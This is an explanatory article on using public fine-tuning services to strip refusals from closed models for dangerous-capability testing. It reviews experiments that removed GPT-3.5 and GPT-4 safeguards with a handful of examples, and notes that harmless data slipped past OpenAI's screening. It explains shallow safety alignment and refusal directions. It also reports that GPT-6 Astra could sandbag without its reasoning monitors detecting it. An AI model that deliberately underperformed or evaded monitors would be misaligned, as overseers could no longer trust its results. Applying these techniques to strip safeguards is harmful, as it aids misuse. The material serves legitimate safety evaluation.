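# Using public fine-tuning services to test what closed AI models can do

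## Refusals, helpful-only models and fine-tuning services

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished AI model on a comparatively small dataset. It slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that a language model's behaviour depends on. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model by downloading its weights. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's servers, and outsiders can use the model only through a service. Some developers sell fine-tuning as part of that service, so that a firm can have, say, a model that sorts its documents by its own categories. The Stanford HAI policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) named OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered such customisation or had announced it.

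The brief raised the concern that small training runs through these services could stop a model from refusing harmful requests. That is a safety problem, but it may also help people who measure risk. An outside tester has to get past a closed model's refusals to measure meaningfully how much the model could help a malicious user.

### What a dangerous capability evaluation measures

A dangerous capability evaluation tests how far a model could help someone do severe harm, or could do that harm on its own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for handling such risks, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the "High" level would significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the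 "Critical" level would open a new route to severe harm and needs safeguards even during development. An evaluation that underestimates a model's capabilities can therefore lead to its release with inadequate safeguards.

OpenAI wants to estimate the full capability that an adversary could extract from a model, so it tests with the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps), and a version of the model that almost never refuses on the test in question. Getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of is called elicitation. OpenAI treats even its best result as a lower bound, since somebody may find a better technique after release. This comes from the second version of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025. Much of the document goes back to 2023, and the company was rewriting it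 by August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The rewrite may change the thresholds, but it seems unlikely to change the reason for testing a model that does not refuse.

A refusal occurs when a model declines to answer a request, which models learn to do in safety training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) write in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI's traditional method teaches a model to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on what the user seems to intend. Refusals can make a test understate what a model can do. Suppose a tester puts 100 questions to a public model, which refuses 40 and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly. The plain score is 45%, but if the model could have answered every refused question correctly, its true score would be 85%. Dropping the refused questions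 gives 75%, but that figure is right only if those questions were no harder than the rest, and there is little reason to assume so when the model refuses the questions that sound most dangerous.

OpenAI uses the top of that range for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. It counts refusals as successes and calls the result a conservative upper bound. *GPT 6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary that quotes this passage, suggests that the few large jumps in Astra's biology scores are artefacts of the adjustment. Counting refusals as successes will rarely understate a danger, but a higher score can mean either that a model is more capable or that it refuses more often.

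It is also not always obvious which answers are refusals. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes refusals on safety grounds from capability limitations, where the model explains that it cannot carry out the requested action. One answer can contain both. Some models, especially in Meta's Llama family, also tend to decline without giving a reason. The study counts these unexplained cases as refusals and answers that only state an inability as non-refusals. This convention is sensible, but a different one would produce different numbers.

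Newer safety training makes it even harder to distinguish refusal from inability. Yuan and colleagues argue that all-or-nothing refusal works poorly for biology and cybersecurity, where a high-level answer is often safe even though the details would be harmful. They therefore train models to give "safe-completions", which can include the safe part of an answer and omit the rest. A tester who gets a correct but vague answer has little way to tell whether safety training suppressed the details or the model couldn't produce them.

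A model may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, reports that Astra could underperform strategically without being detected by the monitors that read its reasoning. This was in adversarial tests that pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the result is much stronger evidence of what Astra can do than of what it tends to do. Anthropic has looked directly for sandbagging in its Claude models. According to the company's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, it drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its dangerous capability evaluations and had another Claude model grade each for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. The sample included transcripts from a version of the model without refusal training. An outsider can also grade transcripts, but normally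 has no such version to compare with the public one.

### Refusals, classifiers and account controls

Trained refusals are only one of the things that can prevent a tester from seeing what a model can do. They are part of the model's weights, so they are present wherever the model runs. Safety classifiers are separate systems that check prompts or answers and block harmful ones, whatever the model itself would do. OpenAI measures Astra's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal training) without these classifiers, and notes that this tests only one layer of protection because the production system adds classifiers and other safeguards.

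According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are configurations of the same model. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block tasks in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted. A tester who gets nothing dangerous out of Fable 5 therefore learns something about its safeguards but little about what the underlying model can do.

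Account-level enforcement depends on who is asking. OpenAI's framework lists two forms of this enforcement alongside the model's own refusals. Monitoring is supposed to catch malicious users before they do harm on an unacceptable scale, and trust-based access admits only people who are unlikely to misuse the model. For example, when OpenAI launched Astra, it blocked advanced functions such as creating exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) and planned to open more complex workflows to trusted users in a programme called Daybreak, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

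These layers interact. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make it refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, so two customers could send the same question and get different answers. This is a particular problem for independent evaluators, because someone who submits several hundred questions about pathogens probably looks much like the people the monitoring is meant to catch. If OpenAI flagged that account, the evaluator would be testing a more cautious model than the one other customers use.

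A helpful-only model is a version made without training to refuse harmful requests, or with that training undone. Depending on how the developer serves it, safety classifiers may still block some answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists a helpful-only model and the ability to switch off classifiers as separate things a developer can grant an evaluator. The developer also keeps account-level control, deciding who may query the model.

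One recent result shows why developers make helpful-only models. In July 2026, Anthropic reported on a test of whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign on its own. The fully trained model refused, so its response did not show whether it could do the task. The helpful-only version attempted the work but remained well below the capability needed for an autonomous operation. This finding was more reassuring than the refusal, and an outsider testing only the public model could not have reached it.

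### How a fine-tuning service works

A fine-tuning API (application programming interface, the means by which a customer's software sends requests to a provider's) lets a customer change a closed model without having a copy of it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes the usual procedure. The customer writes a file of at least 10 examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the model should give. OpenAI recommends starting with 50. The customer then uploads the file, picks a base model and starts a job. OpenAI trains a customised copy on its own machines, which takes minutes or hours. In the guide's sample job record, a run on 1,700 tokens (words or fragments of words) took about fifteen minutes.

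According to OpenAI's guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the company also screens the training file automatically when a job starts. After training, it assesses the new model's behaviour in 13 categories of harmful content and blocks the model if too many examples in any category fail. A model that passes gets an identifier, which the customer uses to send it prompts as with any other OpenAI model. The customer never has access to the weights. Stanford HAI nevertheless argued that such services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, and according to OpenAI's framework, enabling fine-tuning can make an earlier risk assessment out of date. OpenAI is now winding down its service. New users can no longer join, but existing users can still start jobs for some months.

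The guides describe two quite different ways of training. Supervised fine-tuning is imitation. Given a prompt $x$ and the customer's example answer $y$, training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make that answer more probable, token by token, which in the standard formulation means reducing

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the example, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The customer has to supply the right answer, or at least one of the right kind.

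Reinforcement fine-tuning needs no answer to copy. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, a procedure that scores whatever the model produces. The service samples several answers to each prompt, has the grader score them, and shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity that training tries to raise is the average score,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

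where $y$ is now an answer that the model itself has generated and $r$ is the grader's score. OpenAI offers graders that return a number from 0 to 1, by checking for an exact match, measuring the similarity of texts, running a piece of Python code or asking another model for a rating. In the company's worked example, a model answers questions about a fictional firm's security policy. Half the score depends on whether it picks the correct label (yes, no or needs review), and the other half on a second model's rating of its explanation. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes the matching difference in the data: where a supervised example ends with an answer to imitate, a reinforcement example ends with a reference answer.

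Reinforcement fine-tuning only improves a model on tasks it can already do some of the time, which limits its use for capability testing. If every sampled answer scores zero, there is no better answer to reinforce. OpenAI warns customers that a model with a 0% success rate on a task cannot improve through this method, and that a model already at the maximum score will not benefit either. OpenAI also offers it for only one model, o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025 that is now far from the frontier.

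Under either method, the provider keeps control of much of the process. For a supervised job, OpenAI lets the customer adjust three training settings: the batch size (how many examples go into each update), a multiplier on the learning rate (how large each update is) and the number of epochs (passes through the data). The customer cannot replace the loss function, which calculates the value that training tries to reduce, or see what changed inside the model. The customer also cannot opt out of the provider's checks or switch off the classifiers that the provider runs around its models. A customised model is available only until OpenAI retires its base model.

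### How deep the access goes

Charnock and colleagues use three terms for how much access a tester has to a model. Black-box access means the tester can query the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each token, or the ability to fine-tune the model on custom data. White-box access gives a full view of the internals, including the intermediate values the model computes for a prompt, and lets the tester fine-tune the model with their own loss function.

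This scheme classes a helpful-only model as black-box access, since the tester only asks it questions. Fine-tuning on custom data counts as deeper access. An evaluator to whom the developer has lent a helpful-only model may still be better placed than an ordinary paying customer, because the scheme's entry is for *unfiltered* fine-tuning, and a commercial service filters both the data and the finished model. The customer also has to produce indirectly what the developer can supply ready-made. Charnock and colleagues do see particular value in fine-tuning access when ordinary users can fine-tune the model too, presumably because the test then resembles what a malicious customer could do.

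To substitute for the helpful-only model that the developer tests, an outsider's version would have to refuse about as rarely and be about as capable, with no classifier cutting off its answers. Capability is the easiest requirement to overlook. If training removed the refusals but also damaged the model's knowledge, the tester would record a low score and might be wrongly reassured, which is the error the testing was meant to prevent. The question is whether an outsider can build such a model with a customer account and a file of examples.

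## Experiments that removed refusals through commercial services

In August 2023, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. By the end of that year, three groups of researchers had used the service to make models that answered most of the harmful requests in their tests. Two of the groups did this with GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. The models are now old and OpenAI has since changed its checks, so the exact figures are out of date, but they show how little training it took to remove refusals.

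### Three experiments in late 2023

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples was enough to make it comply with most harmful requests. They collected 330 test requests that OpenAI's or Meta's usage policies prohibit, 30 in each of 11 categories such as malware, fraud and physical harm. Before fine-tuning, the model fully complied with 1.8% of them. After a training run on the ten examples, which cost less than $0.20, it complied with 88.8%. Training on 100 examples raised this only slightly, to 91.8%. None of the training examples appeared in the test, so the model had not just memorised answers.

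The group ran the same data on Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta. Its compliance rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with 10 examples and to 80.0% with 100. The two models differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but keeping GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights on OpenAI's servers clearly did not protect its refusals.

*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, November 2023) found that a more capable model resisted no better. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of safety training that uses people's ratings to steer the model.) Training GPT-4 on 340 examples raised the share of 59 test requests it answered from 6.8% (4 requests) to 94.9% (56 requests). With so few requests, the second figure is rather uncertain, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 98%.

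Zhan and colleagues put the cost of the whole procedure at under $245, most of it for writing and preparing the data. Training accounts for about $63, which is partly a guess because OpenAI did not yet sell GPT-4 fine-tuning. They multiplied the fine-tuning price for GPT-3.5 Turbo by 30, the ratio between what OpenAI charged for using the two models.

The 94.9% also comes from favourable conditions, because the test requests came from the same pool as the training requests. Zhan and colleagues wrote another 16 requests that were more complex and potentially more dangerous. The tuned model answered 10 of them when asked directly and the other six only after further conversation, which did not work on the original GPT-4. The result of 10 out of 16 is probably more informative for measuring dangerous capabilities, because an evaluator's questions are likely to be specialised. If a tuned model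 still refuses over a third of them, the results have much the same gap that fine-tuning was supposed to close.

In December 2023, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI reported that 15 harmful examples or 100 harmless ones could remove core safeguards from GPT-4 (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, *We Found Exploits in GPT-4's Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs*). The 15 harmful examples had a much narrower effect, a strong bias against one politician, while the 100 harmless ones affected refusals in general. The group's technical report, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023), found that training on harmless data raised GPT-4's average harmfulness from 1.07 to 4.6, on a scale from 1 to 5, across a public set of 520 requests. After two rounds of this training, the model answered 81% of the harmful requests.

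The researchers sometimes combined the fine-tuned model with a simple prompting aid, so the 81% figure describes what somebody could get out of the model with a little effort, rather than how the model would respond to the same requests put plainly.

### Losing refusals by accident

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals even when the user doesn't intend it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on two public datasets of everyday instructions, the kind researchers use to make models more helpful. The share of harmful requests the model fully complied with rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with one dataset and from 4.5% to 23.9% with the other. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share rose from under 1% to 16.1% and 12.1%, respectively.

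Refusals weakened most for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, and the pattern was similar across both models and all the harmless datasets. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered some subjects more thoroughly than others, or that the pattern may come from the text the models first learned from. Longer training did not weaken refusals further. With one of the datasets, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell from 31.8% after one pass through the data to 23.0% after five. The group attributes this to overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it gets worse at other tasks, including harmful ones.

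This matters mostly to ordinary customers. Stanford HAI gives the example of a company that customises a model for a school app without realising that the training has also weakened the safety measures, and recommends that providers warn customers about this.

The accidental effect is too weak to be of much use to an evaluator. At 31.8%, more than two thirds of the harmful requests still did not get a fully compliant answer. FAR.AI's 81% is not directly comparable, because it comes from a different model and test, and from a setup that sometimes included the prompting aid. The effect may also be smaller in newer models. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that harmless data alone had only a limited effect on two more recent open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Both are small, so they are weak evidence about a large closed model.

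### How the researchers scored the answers

Zhan and colleagues judged by hand which answers were harmful. One author generated the answers, and another sorted them into fully harmful, partially harmful and not harmful without knowing which model had written them. The 94.9% harmful-answer rate includes partially harmful answers, which gave the information but discouraged the user from acting on it.

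Qi and colleagues had too many answers for that, so they used GPT-4 as a judge. They gave it the provider's usage policy, the request, the answer and a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant the model had declined or changed the subject, and 5 meant it had done what the user asked without deviation. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

To check the judge, four of the authors scored 400 of the same answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.54, which is moderate, on the full five-point scale, and 0.79 when they reduced the scale to harmful or not harmful with a cutoff at a score of 3. The second figure is good for a judgement of this kind, but the headline rates use a cutoff of 5, so borderline cases between 4 and 5 affect them.

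The choice of scorer can change the result enormously. Qi and colleagues put the same answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo through five scorers, before and after training on 10 examples:

| Scorer | Flagged before fine-tuning | Flagged after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judge (score of 5) | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Keyword search | 4.6% | 77.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0% | 10.3% |
| Detoxify | 0% | 3.6% |
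| Perspective | 0% | 1.5% |

The bottom three are built to detect toxic or explicit language, and a politely written guide to committing fraud contains none. Keyword search counts an answer as harmful unless it includes one of 49 phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry". This takes little compute and gets the general picture right, but it makes errors in both directions. A model that gives full instructions and then adds that the act is illegal counts as having refused. When a user asked for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, the model wrote one that found no such link. Keyword search recorded this answer as harmful, while the GPT-4 judge gave it a 1.

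The rates before fine-tuning are no more stable. Qi and colleagues used a different system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation) with each dataset, and this alone moved the untuned GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate between 0% and 5.5%. Results differ much more between research groups. In FAR.AI's tests, untuned GPT-3.5 averaged 4.33 out of 5 for harmfulness, and training on 10 examples raised this only to 4.85. When Qi and colleagues gave the untuned model the same 520 requests and scored the answers by keyword, it complied with 0.4%. One possible reason is that FAR.AI also used its prompting aid on the untuned model, and the aid had already got past most of the refusals. The increases the two groups report are therefore not comparable, even where the model and the requests are the same.

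### A compliant answer can be wrong

None of these scores measures whether the answers would work. Qi and colleagues argue that their score reflects quality, since an answer only gets a 5 if it carries out the instruction. That rules out gibberish and evasions. But GPT-4 judged whether an answer appeared to fulfil the request and could not test the instructions, so a fluent, confident but useless answer on a technical subject could easily have received a 5.

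The scores also don't measure how much harm an answer could do. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that judging how realistic and how serious a harm is would take experts in each field. Their 11 categories count equally, so tailored financial advice and political campaigning weigh as much as malware or weapons. Many of the requests test a model's willingness more than its knowledge, because any competent language model can write a scam e-mail once it stops refusing. A dangerous capability evaluation tests tasks where knowledge is the hard part. A score of 88.8% on this test is good evidence that the model had mostly stopped refusing, but very weak evidence about what it could do in a field such as virology.

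The groups did check, using harmless tasks, whether fine-tuning had damaged their models' general abilities. Zhan and colleagues ran GPT-4 on five standard benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, went from 82.0% to 81.3%. The largest fall was three percentage points, on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. One score, on TruthfulQA, went up, but it measured only how informative the answers were. They left out truthfulness because they did not expect their models to be truthful. That omission is reasonable in a demonstration of a security problem, but someone testing capabilities would need to know whether the model's answers are truthful.

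Qi and colleagues got more mixed results with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On MT-Bench, which rates the quality of a model's answers from 1 to 10, training on 100 harmful examples lowered the score from 8.00 to 7.46. Training on one of the everyday instruction datasets lowered it more, to 6.68. On a small set of legal tasks, the model that had lost its refusals got better at the three that required written answers and worse at the four with fixed options. In one of those four, a yes-or-no task about causality, accuracy dropped from 70.9% to 59.8%. When asked for ten court cases relevant to fair use in copyright law, the model cited real ones, while the original model had made up hypothetical cases.

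So even the direction of the change depended on the kind of task. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model and then gives it a multiple-choice biology exam could record a drop of several points that is unrelated to what the original model knows. These checks were sensible for their purpose, but they don't replace testing the tuned model on the subject the evaluator cares about.

### Disclosure to OpenAI and the company's response

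Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them. As far as they knew, none of their training runs had triggered the company's checks. They expected OpenAI to make changes in response, which might prevent other researchers from reproducing the experiments, but they considered this an acceptable trade-off for safer models. They also withheld the harmful requests and answers from general release.

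After Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first disclosed their findings, OpenAI supported more of the same research by granting them $5,000 in API research credits, according to *LLMs Finetuning Safety*, the page that accompanies their code. The smallest training run cost less than $0.20, so the credits could pay for many such runs.

Zhan and colleagues did their work as part of an OpenAI red-teaming effort, in which a developer has people attack its own system to find weaknesses. This is how they could fine-tune GPT-4 before it was on sale. After they reported their findings, OpenAI began to filter out some harmful prompts. When they ran their method again, the filter made refusals harder to remove, but their own training examples still passed it.

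A few weeks later, however, FAR.AI found that the filter for GPT-4 blocked openly harmful datasets that had worked on GPT-3.5 but accepted harmless ones. OpenAI may have tightened its screening in between, but the two groups used different data, which alone could explain the different results.

In 2023, OpenAI treated outsiders who removed its models' refusals as useful, at least when they brought the company their results. This is weak evidence of how it would treat a tester who did the same today without asking. The filters added after these disclosures cannot distinguish a researcher's training file from a criminal's, so reporting the weakness made the method less available to the people who reported it. Stanford HAI's brief called for governments to consider safe harbours, which would legally protect researchers who do such tests responsibly. The brief gave liability as the reason, which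 suggests a reluctance to rely on companies' goodwill.

### Which results still describe a service on offer

New customers can no longer repeat the experiments of 2023, because OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it. Since 2 July, it has also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page.

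OpenAI is also retiring the models. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* (2026), a guide that its publisher checked against OpenAI's documentation in July, lists GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 among the models due to leave the API after 24 September 2026. Any surviving customised copies from these experiments will become unavailable at the same time.

In 2025, Murphy and colleagues removed refusals from GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, at an average of about $50 per training job. This is the best evidence that the problem persisted after the early models. They caution that tests on older closed models reveal little about current ones, because providers have since added screening. The same caution now applies to their own results, since all four models are well behind the frontier.

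OpenAI's withdrawal has not ended fine-tuning of closed models. Tessl, a software vendor, reported after the announcement that Google still offered fine-tuning for Gemini models and Amazon for Anthropic's Claude. The 2023 experiments used neither company's service, so their rates would be a poor guide to what a tester would find there.

The figures also don't apply to reinforcement fine-tuning, because all three groups used supervised fine-tuning. If a model refuses a certain kind of request every time, reinforcement has no compliant answers to reward, so 10 examples seem unlikely to have the effect they had on GPT-3.5 Turbo. There would be some to reward if the model occasionally complied. Little time is left to test this on OpenAI's service, because o4-mini, the only model customers can train with reinforcement there, is on the same retirement list as GPT-4.

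## Why so little training is enough

Developers put a lot of work into safety training, yet in 2023 fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Researchers have since looked for the reason, mostly in open-weight models, where they can inspect what changes. Their explanations differ, but most imply that safety training has a much larger effect on whether a model answers than on its knowledge. Anyone who measures capabilities with a fine-tuned model is relying on that difference.

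### What the training rewards

Supervised fine-tuning reduces a sum, averaged over all the customer's examples, to which each token $y_t$ of an example answer adds $-\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. This term is 0 for a token with a probability of 100% and grows as the token becomes less likely. A token with a probability of 90% adds about 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.1% adds about 6.9. The largest updates therefore come from the tokens the model was least likely to write. For a model that refuses, these are mainly the opening tokens of a compliant answer. The sum also has no term for keeping refusals, so nothing in the training counteracts their loss.

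In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The first few tokens of each answer had by far the highest loss and produced the largest changes to the model's weights. The share of test requests that got a harmful answer rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

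### The first few tokens of an answer

The opening matters so much because safety training itself seems to act mostly there. Qi and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, two small open-weight models, with their safety-trained versions. They gave both versions the same harmful answers and measured, at each position $k$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

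"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" measures the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained model, $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$, and the original, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The divergence is 0 when the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. It was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that, a pattern the paper calls shallow safety alignment.

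Llama-2-7B-Chat also began its answers to 96.1% of the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing the original Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, to start with a refusal phrase cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%. Conversely, safety-trained models gave harmful answers more than half the time when they had to continue from a long enough harmful opening.

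To see why a shallow change can look like a thorough one, split the probability of a harmful answer $h$ into its first token and the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Suppose safety training cuts the first factor from 0.9 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The probability of the whole answer falls from 0.81 to 0.0009, and the model passes its safety tests. To reverse this drop, a small training run only has to restore the first factor.

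Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. The example refusals that people write don't start halfway through one. Reinforcement learning scores the answers a model produces itself, and a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful continuation to penalise.

Qi and colleagues tested the explanation by adding a strong penalty for changing the first five tokens. After training on 100 harmful examples with the penalty, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after ordinary training. The model still learned harmless tasks nearly as well, although it scored 37.4% instead of 41.7% on a set of maths problems. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could use this penalty because it controls the training, but the developer of an open-weight model can't make users adopt it.

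I would expect a model with deeper safety training to hold up better, but the evidence for this is thin.

When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal even after a harmful opening to its answer, it became much harder to manipulate through prompts. Harmful fine-tuning still worked, though sometimes less well. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its method suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, averaged over three models. This made the models more robust to harmful openings, which are an easier test than further training.

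Llama-2 and Gemma also answer immediately. Many current models write out their reasoning first, and the opening of the answer may matter less if that reasoning has already determined whether the model will help.

### A direction inside the model

Another explanation concerns what happens inside the model before it writes anything. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activations. Removing it from an activation $\mathbf{x}$ gives

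$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\mathsf{T}\mathbf{x},$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the direction as a vector of length 1, and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\mathsf{T}\mathbf{x}$ measures how far $\mathbf{x}$ points along it. Everything at right angles to the direction stays the same.

The group tried this on 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but they mostly stopped refusing when the group removed the direction. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that it might be dangerous.

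The edit was less effective on Llama-2 models with their default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. On another set of 159 requests, the edited 70-billion-parameter version complied with 4.4% with that prompt and 62.9% without it.

Later work suggests that refusal depends on more than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. One found families of directions that can each control refusal. The other found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model can answer a request that it still represents as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, although steering along any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused. A tester therefore can't assume that removing one kind of refusal removes them all.

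Arditi and colleagues edited the models directly, which outsiders can't do to a closed model, and fine-tuning may work differently inside the model. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that training on 100 harmless examples raised safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers from near 0% to as much as 85.7%. The internal signal for refusal was still there and still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended up higher.

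This fits how easily the group reversed the damage. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting each answer with a refusal phrase halved the rate of harmful answers without further training. The 85.7% figure is much higher than Murphy and colleagues' results with harmless data would suggest, possibly because the models Guo and colleagues used had less thorough safety training.

Guo and colleagues also measured sharpness, or how sensitive a behaviour is to small changes in the weights. In the last layer, fine-tuning increased sharpness 11.2-fold for refusal but only 1.2-fold for answering science questions, which may be why refusals collapse while knowledge mostly survives. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a related explanation of why fine-tuning even on maths problems can weaken refusals. In this account, the first updates barely change the weights that matter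 for safety, but the curvature of the training objective gradually steers later updates towards them.

### What this predicts for capability tests

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Safety training uses far less data. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) argues that this imbalance makes safety training easy to undo, because a model under further training tends to keep what it learned from the larger dataset and lose what it learned from the smaller one. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues that describes fine-tuning as adding a minimal "wrapper" on top of capabilities that it rarely alters.

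If fine-tuning changes only a model's willingness to answer, the tuned model should do as well as the original on harmless subjects, and its score on dangerous ones should reflect knowledge the original already had. The first prediction holds up reasonably well. For the largest model in each of the five families that Arditi and colleagues tested, removing the refusal direction changed accuracy on MMLU by between −1.4 and +0.1 percentage points. TruthfulQA scores fell in all five, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. That benchmark covers subjects such as conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where it is hard to separate a model's caution from its accuracy.

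Fine-tuning can do more damage than this. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on science questions fell by about 10%. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) chose training settings purely to maximise harmful answers, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model would rarely refuse a dangerous question but would often get it wrong, so a tester should check a tuned model on harmless questions from the same field before trusting a low score.

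The format of the test also affects whether a model refuses. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) studied Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge related to dangerous weapons. As the title indicates, making a model answer with a letter suppresses its refusals. If this holds for closed models, a tester may be able to measure their knowledge by multiple choice without fine-tuning. Removing refusals would then matter most for tasks that need a full written answer.

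These explanations fit models that either comply or refuse, but they are harder to apply to models trained to give safe-completions. Such a model may begin its answer normally and become vague later, so restoring a compliant opening might not bring back the missing details.

How far these explanations apply to large closed models is also unclear. Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not generalise to proprietary or larger models. In the experiments on GPT-4, its refusals disappeared while its benchmark scores barely changed, as the explanations predict. But the researchers could not identify the mechanism responsible because they could not inspect GPT-4's internals.

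### Safety training that resists fine-tuning

Developers might be able to design safety training that isn't so easy to undo. One well-known attempt, TAR, simulates attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, described it as the first method to hold up under the rigorous tests its developers considered. In December 2024, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* cautioned against relying too much on such methods. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison, partly because in earlier tests it had struggled to resist fine-tuning and had damaged unrelated abilities.

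Hossain and colleagues ran the broadest of these independent tests. They tried nine ways of removing safeguards from 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and how convincing they were, and counted only attacks that lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%. At least one attack on every model scored above 0.74.

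TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to about 0.18 before any attack. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. The group itself then applied seven defences to three models, and none of the defences resisted the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

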